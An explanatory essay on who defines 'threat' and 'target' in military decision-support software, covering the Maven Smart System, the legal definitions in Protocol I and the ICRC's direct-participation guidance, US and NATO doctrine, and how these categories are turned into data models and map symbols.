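# Who defines a threat or a target in military decision-support AI

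## What a military decision-support system does and why its categories matter

A military decision-support system is software that gathers information and proposes classifications or options, which a person may accept or reject. It might mark a shape in a drone video as a probable truck, collect the intelligence reports that mention a particular bridge, or list the aircraft that could reach a given spot within ten minutes. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such software back to the 1970s, when it relied on decision trees that developers built by hand. Newer systems learn patterns from large sets of examples. In both kinds of system, people choose the categories in advance, and in military systems these include threat, anomaly and target. The software applies them before a commander sees the results.

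Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human input at the time of the attack. Armed forces have had simple versions for decades, such as the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar transmitters. With a decision-support system, a person decides whether to act on the software's classification. Wood and colleagues argue that the problems of narrow autonomous weapons are mostly about reliability, whereas decision support brings in a person who may rely too heavily on the software's output. They also separate software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, which means formally proposing that a person or object be considered for attack. Both kinds of software can make the same mistake about the same truck, but far fewer steps separate a mistaken nomination from an attack.

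How much the person does varies. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports that staff at the US data company Palantir said in May 2026 that an operator using their platform can approve a target and leave the software to connect the sensor to the weapon. In one example, the platform sends a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. This still counts as decision support, since a person approves the target and a person fires. But nearly all the human judgement is then exercised in those two acts, which depend on a category that somebody else may have set.

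### Where software classifies in the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle runs from a commander's aim to an assessment of what a strike did. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists the steps in between as the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practises them in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers find potential targets, identify them, locate them, filter them down to the lawful ones, prioritise those, assign them to firing units and fire. Analysts then examine the damage. Software in the Maven Smart System, the US military's flagship platform for this work, now helps with nearly every step.

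| Step | What people do | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | The commander states what the operation must achieve | Public accounts describe no classification here |
| Finding | Analysts look for possible targets | Computer-vision models pick objects out of video and satellite images |
| Identifying | Analysts confirm or reject the proposed category | The models propose what the object is |
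| Locating | Analysts check the position | One map shows the object beside data from other sensors |
| Filtering | Commanders and their advisers decide whether an attack would be lawful | A digital workflow carries the request up the chain of command |
| Prioritising | Staff decide which targets come first | A target board sorts entries into columns |
| Assigning | Staff choose a weapon | An algorithm ranks the aircraft and weapons available |
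| Firing | A person orders the strike | The order goes out from the same screen |
| Assessing | Analysts judge the damage | The platform stores their assessments |

Most of the classifying happens at the finding and identifying steps, and every later step relies on the results. A legal adviser at the filtering step asks whether a rocket launcher is a military objective, the legal category of objects that armed forces may attack. The earlier steps have already identified the object in the picture as a rocket launcher, at least provisionally.

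### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to troops. It started with drone video, because cameras over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards. The Maven Smart System is one product of the project, and the two names are often confused. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, "Maven" covers a wider programme that also builds models for recognising targets, while the Smart System is the platform that displays those models' output.

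From 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. Under a March 2026 memo, all oversight of the platform was to move to the AI office. Probasco counts at least 21 private companies that helped develop the 18th Airborne Corps's version. With so many organisations involved, probably no single person or office decided that a certain shape counts as a target.

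The platform is also no longer used only by specialists. In September 2026, a senior Pentagon official said it had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A licence that took effect in October made it available to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

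In 2024 the deployment at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, a figure that CSIS takes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The platform combines material that bears on a targeting decision, including drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, on one map. When a vision model detects a kind of object it has learned to recognize, a yellow box appears around the object on the user's screen. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the model's proposed category.

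Another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, uses large language models (the kind of software behind chatbots) to let users ask questions about the data in plain English, work through documents and draft possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that these models can also look for patterns over time across thousands of detections. This is classification too, and it is harder to check than a box drawn around a truck, because a statement that activity at a depot looks unusual doesn't show the analyst what the model picked out.

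Anthropic's model Claude supplied this layer until the company and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over the terms of its use. In September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has since said in an interview that the change is complete, that it did not disrupt operations, and that the replacements are models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* summarises the interview. Uninterrupted operations would not show whether the new models group the same reports in the way Claude did.

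Moving from a detection to a nomination takes few steps, as Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated at a Palantir event in March 2026. In an unofficial transcript, Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, he moves a detection into a targeting workflow with "left click, right click, left click", and Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes the same words. The detection then appears on a target board, whose columns are deliberate, dynamic, in execution and complete, according to Flecto's summary of the video. Staff plan for deliberate targets in advance, while dynamic ones turn up too late for that. Software then ranks the aircraft that could make the strike by criteria such as time to target, fuel and munitions, and the user picks one. Although a person clicks at every stage, the model's category presumably stays with the entry unless somebody changes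 it.

### One truck and four sources of error

Arguments about these systems often fail to distinguish between the definition of a category, the ontology, the labels and the threshold. A hypothetical example that helps to separate them is a six-wheeled truck standing by a tree line with something long under a tarpaulin.

A definition states in words what belongs to a category. For example, a command's guidance might define a mobile rocket launcher as any vehicle that can carry and fire artillery rockets. Whether a truck with a tarpaulin over its bed fits that definition depends on what is under the tarpaulin, and two officers can read the definition and disagree about whether the truck fits.

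An ontology is a structured description of the kinds of things a system recognises, their properties and how they relate. For the truck, it might contain the type "vehicle", a subtype "launcher", properties for position and time of last sighting, and a link to the military unit that owns it. If the only subtypes are "launcher", "armoured vehicle" and "civilian car", an army water tanker fits none of them, and whoever enters it must choose a wrong one.

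A label is the category attached to an example from which a model learns. Months before anyone saw this truck, an annotator looked at a photograph of a similar one and marked it "launcher". If the annotators marked covered trucks as launchers whenever they were in doubt, the model will tend to do the same. (Engineers also say "label" for the name that a finished model puts on a new image. That is a prediction, and the word makes it sound more settled than it is.)

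A threshold is the score above which a system places something in a category. If the model gives the truck a score of 0.72 for "launcher", a yellow box appears in the video when the threshold is 0.70 but not when it is 0.80, even though the truck, the model and the guidance are the same in both cases.

Now suppose that the tarpaulin covered drainage pipes. The repair depends on where the fault lay, so it doesn't help much to say that "the AI got it wrong". If the guidance was too broad, commanders and lawyers have to rewrite it. If the ontology had no type for an ordinary cargo truck, the people who maintain the data model (the ontology as built into software) have to add one. If the labels were bad, someone has to relabel the data and retrain the model, which can take a long time. If the threshold was wrong, an engineer may be able to change it in a minute. Each of these people could truthfully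 say that they weren't responsible for the other three parts.

### Decision space

Decision space means the facts, options and time available to a decision-maker. An outsider can examine three parts of it: what the decision-maker can see, what the default is, and how much time is left.

Visible information includes whatever the screen shows a person without their having to look for it. The truck that scored 0.72 against a threshold of 0.80 is still in the footage, but with well over a hundred feeds coming in, probably no one will look for it. Probasco notes that the Maven Smart System can also restrict data and tailor the interface to a user's role or clearance, so an analyst and the commander who relies on her may be working from different information.

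A default is the value a record holds, or the action that follows, if nobody intervenes. A field may read "unknown" or "suspect" until someone edits it, and a ranked list of strike options always puts one option first. Defaults matter because of framing effects, which means that people tend to choose differently when the same facts are presented differently. Wood and colleagues warn that even when humans make the whole decision, the way a system presents its recommendations may incline people to take them for granted.

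A target's category also affects how much time staff spend on it. A truck classed as a deliberate target may get days of staff work, while the same truck classed as a dynamic target gets far less because staff expect it to drive away. Software that finds and sorts objects faster can also give the commander more time, which she may use to check the target or to strike more targets.

The claim to test is that whoever sets the categories controls part of the decision space. Kamien (2026), in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, makes a stronger claim. He calls the ontology and the data it organises a "map", and argues that whoever controls the map controls which situations the system flags, which it leaves out and how it ranks the options that leaders see. In his hypothetical example, engineers have tuned a warning threshold to one adversary. When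 a different adversary moves its forces, an experienced regional analyst sees preparations for a crisis, but the system still shows green. Kamien discloses that his company sells intelligence and wargaming products to national security clients, so he has an interest in how the Pentagon writes its contracts. "Controls" also seems too strong, because the analyst saw the preparations even though the system did not flag them. The weaker claim is more plausible, and it leaves open how large a part of the decision space the categories control.

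*Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, studies the international classification of diseases, schemes for recording nurses' work, and racial classification in South Africa under apartheid. Bowker and Star argued that every category makes some things visible and hides others, and that people who use a classification every day tend to stop noticing it and forget that somebody made it. In their harshest case, apartheid, an official's racial classification of a person determined where that person could live and whom they could marry. These cases are not evidence about targeting software, but they are a good reason to examine who assigns its categories.

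Pentagon officials and Palantir disagree, arguing that commanders keep control because they write the rules and a person approves each strike. According to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, Stanley told a conference that "you always have the human who will analyze the situation," and he expects that human to apply context and legal intent. Sankar likewise describes targeting as a process and denies that it leaves the choice to a machine. Neither is neutral, since Stanley's office runs the platform and Sankar's company sells it. Still, Probasco's interviews give their view some support by showing that users have some power over the categories. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it, within a programme that ran on 90-day cycles of development and testing.

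However, approval guards better against false identifications than against missed ones. A commander who reviews nominations can reject a cargo truck that the system marked as a launcher, but she never sees a launcher that the system failed to mark. She may even miss the error with the truck if her only evidence is the record that the system assembled. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the person who approves can get evidence that did not pass through the system's categories, and whether there is time to use it.

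## Defining threat and target in law, doctrine and rules of engagement

A commander reviewing a target nomination can judge it by definitions that predate the software. These come from treaties, military doctrine, and rules of engagement, which are a government's orders to its own forces about when they may use force. The same words mean different things in each. US doctrine may treat a person as a "target" even though the law forbids attacking him, and soldiers may lawfully shoot someone who was on no target list.

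### When an object is a military objective

For objects, the main definition is in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that more than 170 states have joined. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it uses a similar definition. To meet the definition in Article 52(2), an object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

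The truck by the tree line shows how the four words in the first condition differ. If it is a rocket launcher, it qualifies by nature, since armies build launchers for fighting. A civilian cargo truck qualifies by use while it carries artillery shells to a battery. "Purpose" means intended future use, so an empty truck could qualify if there is good evidence that a unit will load it with shells tomorrow. "Location" covers places that matter because of where they are, such as a mountain pass. A camera may be enough to establish nature. Use often takes longer observation or a second source, and purpose requires evidence of someone's plans.

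Governments disagree about what counts as "military action". The United States includes anything that supports an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining" capability, and American aircraft bombed Islamic State's oil tankers in 2015 partly because oil sales paid for the group's fighting. Critics argue that by this reasoning almost any profitable export would qualify.

The second condition depends on the attacker's own plans. Suppose enemy reinforcements must cross a bridge to reach the front. Destroying it offers a definite advantage to a commander who wants to stop them. But if she plans to send her own tanks over it soon, destroying it may offer her none, even though the bridge and the enemy's use of it are the same.

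Many objects serve civilians and soldiers at once, and allies disagree about what to call them. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), a hospital that the enemy also uses as a command post keeps its protected status and counts as "dual use" if it still treats patients. In a formal reservation, the United States answered that objects "are either military objectives or they are not", and warned that an enemy could otherwise shield a command post by putting it in a working hospital. Germany objected to a different passage because it considers a dual-use facility a valid military objective by definition. Neither government accepts "dual use" as an intermediate status between civilian and military. The patients still matter legally, because an attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and hospitals have special protection, including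 a right to a warning. A reviewer who finds "dual use" in a target record therefore needs to know whose definition it follows.

### When a person loses protection

Article 50 of the Protocol defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to certain other fighting groups listed in the Third Geneva Convention. Article 51(3), reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

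In cases of doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian and, under Article 52(3), must presume that houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilians are not contributing to military action. The United States told NATO in 2021 that customary law contains no such presumption for people or objects, and that a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. The Pentagon moved towards its allies' position in July 2023, when it revised its Law of War Manual. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Britain accepted the rule for persons when it ratified the Protocol in 1998, but only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the evidence. None of these texts gives a percentage, so an operator can't tell from a model's score of 0.72 for "launcher"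 whether the case is legally doubtful.

The Protocol also leaves "direct part" undefined. The gap matters most in wars against armed groups, whose members often wear no uniform, and the treaty rules for those wars do not define "civilian" either. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the Conventions, tried to fill it. Its legal adviser Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, set out three criteria, and an act must meet all of them:

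1. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
2. There must be a direct causal link between the act and the harm, or between the harm and a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* puts this plainly as harm "in one step", and contrasts it with harm in unspecified future operations.
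3. The act must be specifically designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front meets all three criteria. A civilian who drives the same ammunition from a factory to a port does not, because too many steps separate the drive from any harm. A robber who shoots a soldier for his wallet causes harm directly, but he isn't doing it for either side.

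Melzer's guidance also allows an enemy to attack people at any time, including when they are asleep, if their lasting job in an armed group is to fight. The group's recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless their work also includes taking a direct part in hostilities.

According to the law-of-war scholar Michael Schmitt, about forty experts took part in the project in a personal capacity, and the ICRC published the result as its own view after some of them asked for their names to be left off. Schmitt and other critics think the guidance treats armies and armed groups unequally, because an army's cook is a soldier and so a lawful target, while an armed group's cook is a civilian. The United States uses a wider test, under which a person may belong to a hostile group through formal membership or through the work he does for it.

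The word "threat" appears in none of these tests. The ICRC's online casebook gives a closed list of those whom an armed force may directly target: combatants, fighters, civilians directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives. A sleeping soldier is a lawful target even though he endangers nobody that night. A teenager who tells his friends he will join the insurgents next year may well become dangerous, but he is not a lawful target, because he has done nothing that meets the criteria. A high threat score may be a good reason to look at someone more closely, but it can't replace a finding about that person's status or conduct.

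### Targets in doctrine

US joint doctrine uses "target" more broadly than the law uses "military objective". In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a target is an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that the military is considering for "possible engagement or action". It may be a facility, an individual, a virtual entity, a piece of equipment or an organisation. The action need not be an attack. For example, staff might nominate a radio station for jamming or an official for persuasion. A target's importance depends on how much acting on it would advance the commander's objectives, so two commanders could reasonably rank the same depot differently.

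Compliance with the law of war is a separate requirement in the same publication. An entry on a target board therefore may show only that somebody thought the entity was worth acting on. A reader would need another field or document to learn whether a lawyer had looked at it.

NATO's definition is even broader. It covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which lethal or non-lethal means could create an effect, including an effect on people's attitudes. The United States reserved the right to keep its own, narrower definition in coalition operations. In that reservation, it defined a target by its function "for the threat", whereas the 2018 text used "for the adversary". "Threat" here means the enemy and implies no judgement about how dangerous any particular person is.

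### Hostile act and hostile intent

Rules of engagement, by contrast, give threat a defined role. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005) govern how US forces defend themselves anywhere in the world. They define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that the rules designate, and hostile intent as the threat of imminent force against any of them. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and the person deciding must consider all the facts known at the time. Part of the document is secret, but the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) directs readers to unclassified excerpts in a US Army legal manual, the *Operational Law Handbook*. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) urges military lawyers and operators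 to "speak the same language" when they draft such rules.

A finding of hostile intent is a judgement about behaviour, often made by a young soldier with seconds to decide, and it doesn't require anyone to have nominated a target. The same rules also allow a senior authority to declare a force hostile, after which soldiers may attack its members without first seeing them do anything threatening.

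A broad reading of hostile intent can lead soldiers to kill civilians. In a study of how states use the concept, Gaston (2017) describes Afghan civilians whom international forces killed because they came too close to a convoy or checkpoint, ran away when troops approached, or tended irrigation ditches. The soldiers had assumed that this behaviour signalled an imminent threat. Gaston also notes that a broad concept gives soldiers the flexibility to respond to real dangers. A camera can detect someone running away or digging beside a road, but it usually cannot detect an innocent reason for doing so.

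### One administrator under three definitions

Suppose an armed group holds a town and pays a woman a salary to run the water supply and pay the teachers. She carries no weapon and has nothing to do with the group's operations.

Under the ICRC's criteria she is a civilian, and an enemy may not attack her. Her work may make the group more popular, but it doesn't cause military harm in one step. Her salary and opinions make no difference. If she relayed the positions of army patrols to fighters waiting in ambush, she would lose her protection while she did so.

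Under the doctrinal definition she could well be a target, because she performs a function for the adversary. Planners might nominate her because they want to persuade her to keep the water running after the group has gone. Her name could then be in the same database as the names of people the military plans to kill.

Under the rules of engagement, the answer depends on what she is doing at that moment. At her desk she shows no hostile intent. If she drives fast towards a checkpoint at dusk, a frightened soldier who knows nothing about her job may decide that she is showing it. The answer could change again if a government declared the whole group hostile, because it would then depend on whether she belongs to the group. An analyst who applied the US functional test loosely might take her salary as proof that she does. The entry "Member of the group: yes" would correctly record that she is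 on the payroll, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that anyone may attack her.

### How the United States widened its categories

A signature strike targets people whose identities are unknown because their behaviour matches a pattern that analysts associate with militants. The United States carried out such strikes in Pakistan and Yemen. Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the New York Times in May 2012 that some officials thought the signatures were too loose. People in the State Department joked that the CIA took three men doing jumping jacks for a training camp. Men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be bomb-makers or farmers.

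Becker and Shane also reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence after their deaths proved them innocent. The government denied this in a 2013 policy statement and again in 2016, saying it did not deem all military-age males near a target to be combatants. The method of counting remains in dispute. If unidentified dead men were counted as combatants by default, mistaken strikes would be recorded as successful, and anyone who used those records to check how well the signatures work would overestimate their accuracy.

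In September 2025, US forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean, and later in the eastern Pacific, that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs. The strikes had killed more than 100 people by the end of that year. In a notice to Congress, which the press reported in October, the administration asserted that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and called the smugglers "unlawful combatants".

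That label applies only in an armed conflict. The usual test for an armed conflict with a non-state group requires that the group be armed and organised and that violence between the parties be sustained. The administration argues that the cartels' trafficking kills so many Americans that it amounts to an armed attack. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, rejected this in October 2025 and called for the strikes to stop. Outside armed conflict, officials may use lethal force only as a last resort against someone who poses an imminent threat to life.

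Even if there is an armed conflict, the crews do not fit the ICRC's criteria well. An overdose in Ohio is many causal steps from a boat off Venezuela, and most crews presumably work for money rather than to help one side defeat another. Press accounts of a classified Justice Department opinion describe a different argument, in which the drugs themselves are the military objective because their sale pays for the cartels' violence. This "war-sustaining" reading would at most justify destroying the cocaine. The attacker would still have to count the people on board as civilians when weighing the expected harm, unless another argument made them combatants.

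### Ukraine's points for targets

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme assigns points to categories of target. Units submit video of their strikes and spend the points they earn on drones and other equipment in an online government market. The official values are secret, but officials have disclosed several. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's new point-based rewards system for drone operators* gave an early list, with 6 points for killing a soldier, 20 for damaging a tank, 40 for destroying one and up to 50 for a mobile rocket launcher. In September 2025 the government doubled the points for soldiers. Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* reports that the director of Brave1, the state agency that runs the market, later gave a figure of 12 for a casualty, with the tank values unchanged. Destroying a tank had earned almost as much as killing seven soldiers,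 but after the change it earned only a little more than killing three.

The point values have kept changing. In April 2026 Ukraine began awarding twice as many points for killing a drone pilot as for killing an infantryman, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine awards double points for killing Russian drone pilots compared with infantry* (2026). The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system* announced points for snipers, mobile fire groups and army aviation, and a multiplier for innovative uses of unmanned systems. The latest change, on 4 December 2026, gives short-range air defence units five times as many points for downing a jet-powered drone as for a piston-engined one, according to Laichter's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (2026). It is meant to encourage crews to use new weapons such as fast interceptor drones, because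 until recently it mostly took aircraft to bring down jet-powered drones.

It is hard to tell how much the higher point values affected the number of reported casualties. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026) reports Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov's remarks that raising the points for personnel "paid off" and that more than 35,300 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in March 2026. For September 2025, officials had credited the competing drone teams with 18,000 killed or wounded. *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* reports that 400 units were taking part when officials gave that figure, up from 95 in August. By April, about 95% of drone units had joined. More units filing reports would raise the total whatever the point values.

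In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post report, Brave1's director explains that the battlefield was also changing, because Russia had pulled its equipment back from the front and was sending small groups of infantry instead. On his account, prices responded to the available targets at least as much as they influenced which targets units chose. But the incentive is large. According to Laichter, units ordered $1 billion of equipment through the market in its first year.

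Russian soldiers and tanks were already lawful targets before they were assigned points, and a point value doesn't make anyone a lawful target. The risk is in doubtful cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a video, submitted for points, in which a Russian soldier sees a drone almost on top of him, raises his hands above his head and begins to run. The law protects a soldier who clearly shows that he intends to surrender, but not one who is merely fleeing. His raised hands suggest surrender, but his running suggests flight, and the clip cuts out. Two videos can confirm the kill, but the category "infantryman", worth 12 points, doesn't record what he was trying to do.

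### Who can contest a definition

| Definition | Who wrote it | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians and military objectives in Protocol I | States, at a conference that ended in 1977 | States, through reservations; courts, usually long after an attack |
| The three criteria for direct participation | The ICRC, after consulting experts | Any state, since the guidance is not binding |
| "Target" in US doctrine | The Joint Chiefs of Staff | Commanders in exceptional circumstances; allies, by keeping their own doctrine |
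| Hostile act and hostile intent | The Joint Chiefs of Staff | Commanders, through their superiors; outsiders, as far as the text is public |
| Drug-boat crews as combatants | The US president and his lawyers | Congress and, in principle, the courts |
| Points in Ukraine | The Cabinet of Ministers | Ministers and parliament; the public sees only some of the values |

The power to contest a definition may achieve little in practice. In October 2025, for example, the US Senate voted down a resolution to halt the boat strikes. Ukraine's scheme rests on a cabinet resolution, which ministers amended for the December change, according to Novynarnia's *За збиття реактивних дронів військовим нараховуватимуть уп'ятеро більше бойових балів* (2026). That resolution is public, so a member of parliament could at least ask about it. The people classified under these definitions, such as the administrator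 or a boat's crew, cannot challenge the result before an attack.

### Why the standards resist fixed fields

The legal tests often depend on facts that change within hours, which makes them hard to record in a database, since a database works best with values that stay true until somebody edits them. Some of the facts are not about the object itself. Whether a bridge is a military objective depends partly on the attacker's current plans, which won't be in the bridge's record. A cargo truck carrying shells stops qualifying as a military objective by use once the driver has unloaded them, unless there is evidence that he will go back for more. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection only "for such time as" he does so, and lawyers still disagree about when that time starts and ends.

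The US Joint Chiefs of Staff recognise a similar problem in their doctrine. They note that targets continually change in priority, and they list among a target's characteristics how long it will remain identifiable as a threat before it blends into its surroundings. They also warn that a target's function is often difficult to discern, even though its function is what makes it a target.

Some of this can be recorded in database fields without much loss, such as where the truck was, when a sensor last saw it, and what an analyst saw in its bed. But the legal conclusion holds only for a particular time, plan and body of evidence. A record might safely state that a named legal adviser judged the bridge a military objective on 3 March, for a given operation and on the evidence attached. If the record states only that the bridge is a military objective, a commander who opens it in June can't tell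 whether that is still true.

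## Turning the definition into a data model

A legal adviser can explain in a paragraph why a bridge is a military objective this week. Software needs data it can sort, search and draw on a map, so somebody has to break that paragraph into fields. Suppose a four-storey building has a clinic on the ground floor, families on the next two floors, and a radio room on the top floor that an armed group runs mostly at night.

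### From a paragraph to a record

Suppose engineers start from Article 52(2), under which the building can become a military objective through its use. They have to make five choices.

1. They choose the record types, meaning the kinds of thing that get a record of their own. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), a US instruction on developing targets, has separate annexes for facilities and individuals, so a model built on it would probably need at least those two. If each use of a building also gets a record, the clinic and the radio room can appear side by side.
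2. They choose the fields for each type, such as position, function and owner, and decide which ones a user may leave blank.
3. They choose the permitted values. A field can accept any text or only the entries on a menu. Menus make records easier to search and count, but nobody can enter a value that the menu lacks.
4. They choose the relations between records, such as "this unit occupies that building", and how many of each relation a record may have.
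5. They choose the permitted actions: who may create a record, correct it, nominate the object for attack or withdraw the nomination.

An engineer could make all five choices in an afternoon without talking to a lawyer. But if the data model allows only one occupant per building, a building that houses both a clinic and an armed group will be recorded as having only one of them.

The choice of which record holds the label "target" also matters. In *Appendix F*, a US Army data dictionary, a code assigns the subtype "TARGET" to an item on an action's list of objectives. The label therefore describes the item's role in a plan. If engineers stored the label in a building's own record instead, it would stay there after the plan had changed.

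### Standard identity on military displays

MIL-STD-2525 is the US standard for military map symbols, and APP-6 is NATO's counterpart. Both give every detected object a standard identity, which determines the colour and shape of the frame around its symbol.

| Standard identity | What it means | Usual frame |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has evaluated the object yet | Yellow, broken outline |
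| Unknown | Somebody has evaluated it but could not identify it | Yellow |
| Assumed friend | It is probably a friend, without confirmation | Blue, broken outline |
| Friend | It belongs to friendly forces | Blue |
| Neutral | It neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | Green |
| Suspect | Its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality make it potentially hostile | Red, broken outline |
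| Hostile | It belongs to an opponent and contributes to the threat | Red |

For exercises, the standards add "joker" and "faker", which mark friendly forces playing suspect and hostile ones.

A track's symbol code includes its identity. In examples from the software project projectqai, the second letter marks whether an air track is hostile (SHAP), unknown (SUAP) or neutral (SNAP), where the letters in parentheses are the start of each code.

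The standards treat "civilian" as part of what an object is, rather than as one of the values. They have symbols for civil aircraft, merchant ships and, in the 2014 edition of the US standard, civilian organisations on land. A merchant ship can therefore be neutral, unknown or suspect. This is reasonable, because a neutral country's warship is not civilian, and a civilian may support the enemy. But it means that a "neutral" object is not necessarily protected, and a "hostile" one is not necessarily lawful to attack.

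The four-storey building has only one frame, so an operator who marks it hostile because of the radio room also puts the clinic inside the red outline. She could place a second symbol on the same spot, but she would have to think of it, and the next system would have to keep both symbols.

### Formal ontologies and the Joint Doctrine Ontology

A formal ontology defines its terms in logic, so a computer can check whether they are consistent. Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) covers only the most general terms. Semantic Arts' *A Knowledge Model for Explainable Military AI* describes it as an international standard that its maintainers keep to about 30 classes. BFO separates things that persist, such as trucks, from processes they take part in, such as journeys. It has no class for threats or targets, so specialists have to add those in their own ontologies. In early 2024 the Pentagon and the US intelligence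 agencies adopted BFO as a baseline for building such ontologies.

Forrest Hare, a retired Air Force targeting officer, uses BFO in a model for the Defense Intelligence Agency. One of his problems is how to tell whether the truck in today's image is the same one that appeared in yesterday's. Existing records work fairly well for buildings, which don't move, but a useful record of a truck has to tie each sighting to a place and a time.

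*The Ontology of Command and Control (C2)* (Smith, Miettinen and Mandrick, 2009) proposed a core vocabulary for planning and directing military forces. The vocabulary was drawn from doctrine, including the Army's targeting process, and specialised areas such as strike operations were left to groups of experts. The paper's sample of 27 candidate terms includes military, criminal, humanitarian and governmental organisations but has no term for a civilian or a protected object, although the full vocabulary might include them.

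The sample does list "military objective" under planning and analysis, where it probably means the goal of an operation, not the legal category. If engineers merged a planner's data with a lawyer's because both used the phrase, they would confuse the goals of operations with physical objects such as buildings.

Morosoff, Rudnicki and colleagues (2015), in *Joint Doctrine Ontology*, started from the Pentagon's dictionary, which then had about 2,800 terms. They planned to work through doctrine one publication at a time, first adding words that the definitions use but the dictionary doesn't define, such as "commander". They would then rewrite each definition in the form "an A is a B that does C". An artillery vehicle, for example, is a vehicle designed to transport one or more artillery weapons. Finally, they would translate the definitions into the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard language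 that lets programs check the definitions for contradictions.

The rewriting exposed faults in the dictionary. It called an operational area, which is a piece of ground, an "overarching term". It defined a contingency operation partly as one that the Secretary of Defense designates as such, which is circular. Better wording probably wouldn't do much to fix the circularity, because the designation itself makes an operation a contingency operation. A computer can store the designation but can't infer it from what the troops are doing. The same is true of a government's declaration that a force is hostile.

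Morosoff and colleagues had published some examples by the time they wrote, but the project was unfinished and most of its benefits were still only expected. They limited it to terminology because an earlier project, Battle Management Language, had tried to express doctrine and a commander's intent without ambiguity and, by their account, had not achieved this for doctrine.

Two related projects at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, each reportedly cut the number of people needed to monitor critical information by 20% and helped staff find that information one to three days sooner. In one project, the developers first tried to tell military capabilities apart by their official descriptions, but failed because the descriptions were ambiguous and overlapped. They had to add lists of associated words and train a model on users' past entries. That made the system work,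 but a reviewer can no longer find the whole meaning of a category by reading its definition.

### Palantir's objects, links and actions

Palantir publishes documentation of its defence data model for outside developers. The model consists of objects (records of things), their properties and the links between them. Users change the records through actions. Palantir also defines "interfaces", each setting the minimum that several record types have in common. An application written for every kind of organisation will also find military units, because Palantir defines a unit as a kind of organisation.

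The closest fit for the four-storey building is Palantir's *Facility* interface, which covers "static military structures". A facility must have a location, an affiliation such as hostile or friendly, a country of allegiance and an operational status. Its function is a single optional text field. The interface has no field for protected status, the presence of civilians or confidence in the classification. A customer can add such fields to its own record type, but a developer who relies only on the shared interface may not know they exist.

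A target links to a different kind of record, which Palantir's *Targetable Entity* defines as a "corporeal asset with military significance". Military significance is a much looser test than Article 52(2), which requires an effective contribution and a definite advantage. "Corporeal" is narrower than US doctrine, which also allows virtual targets.

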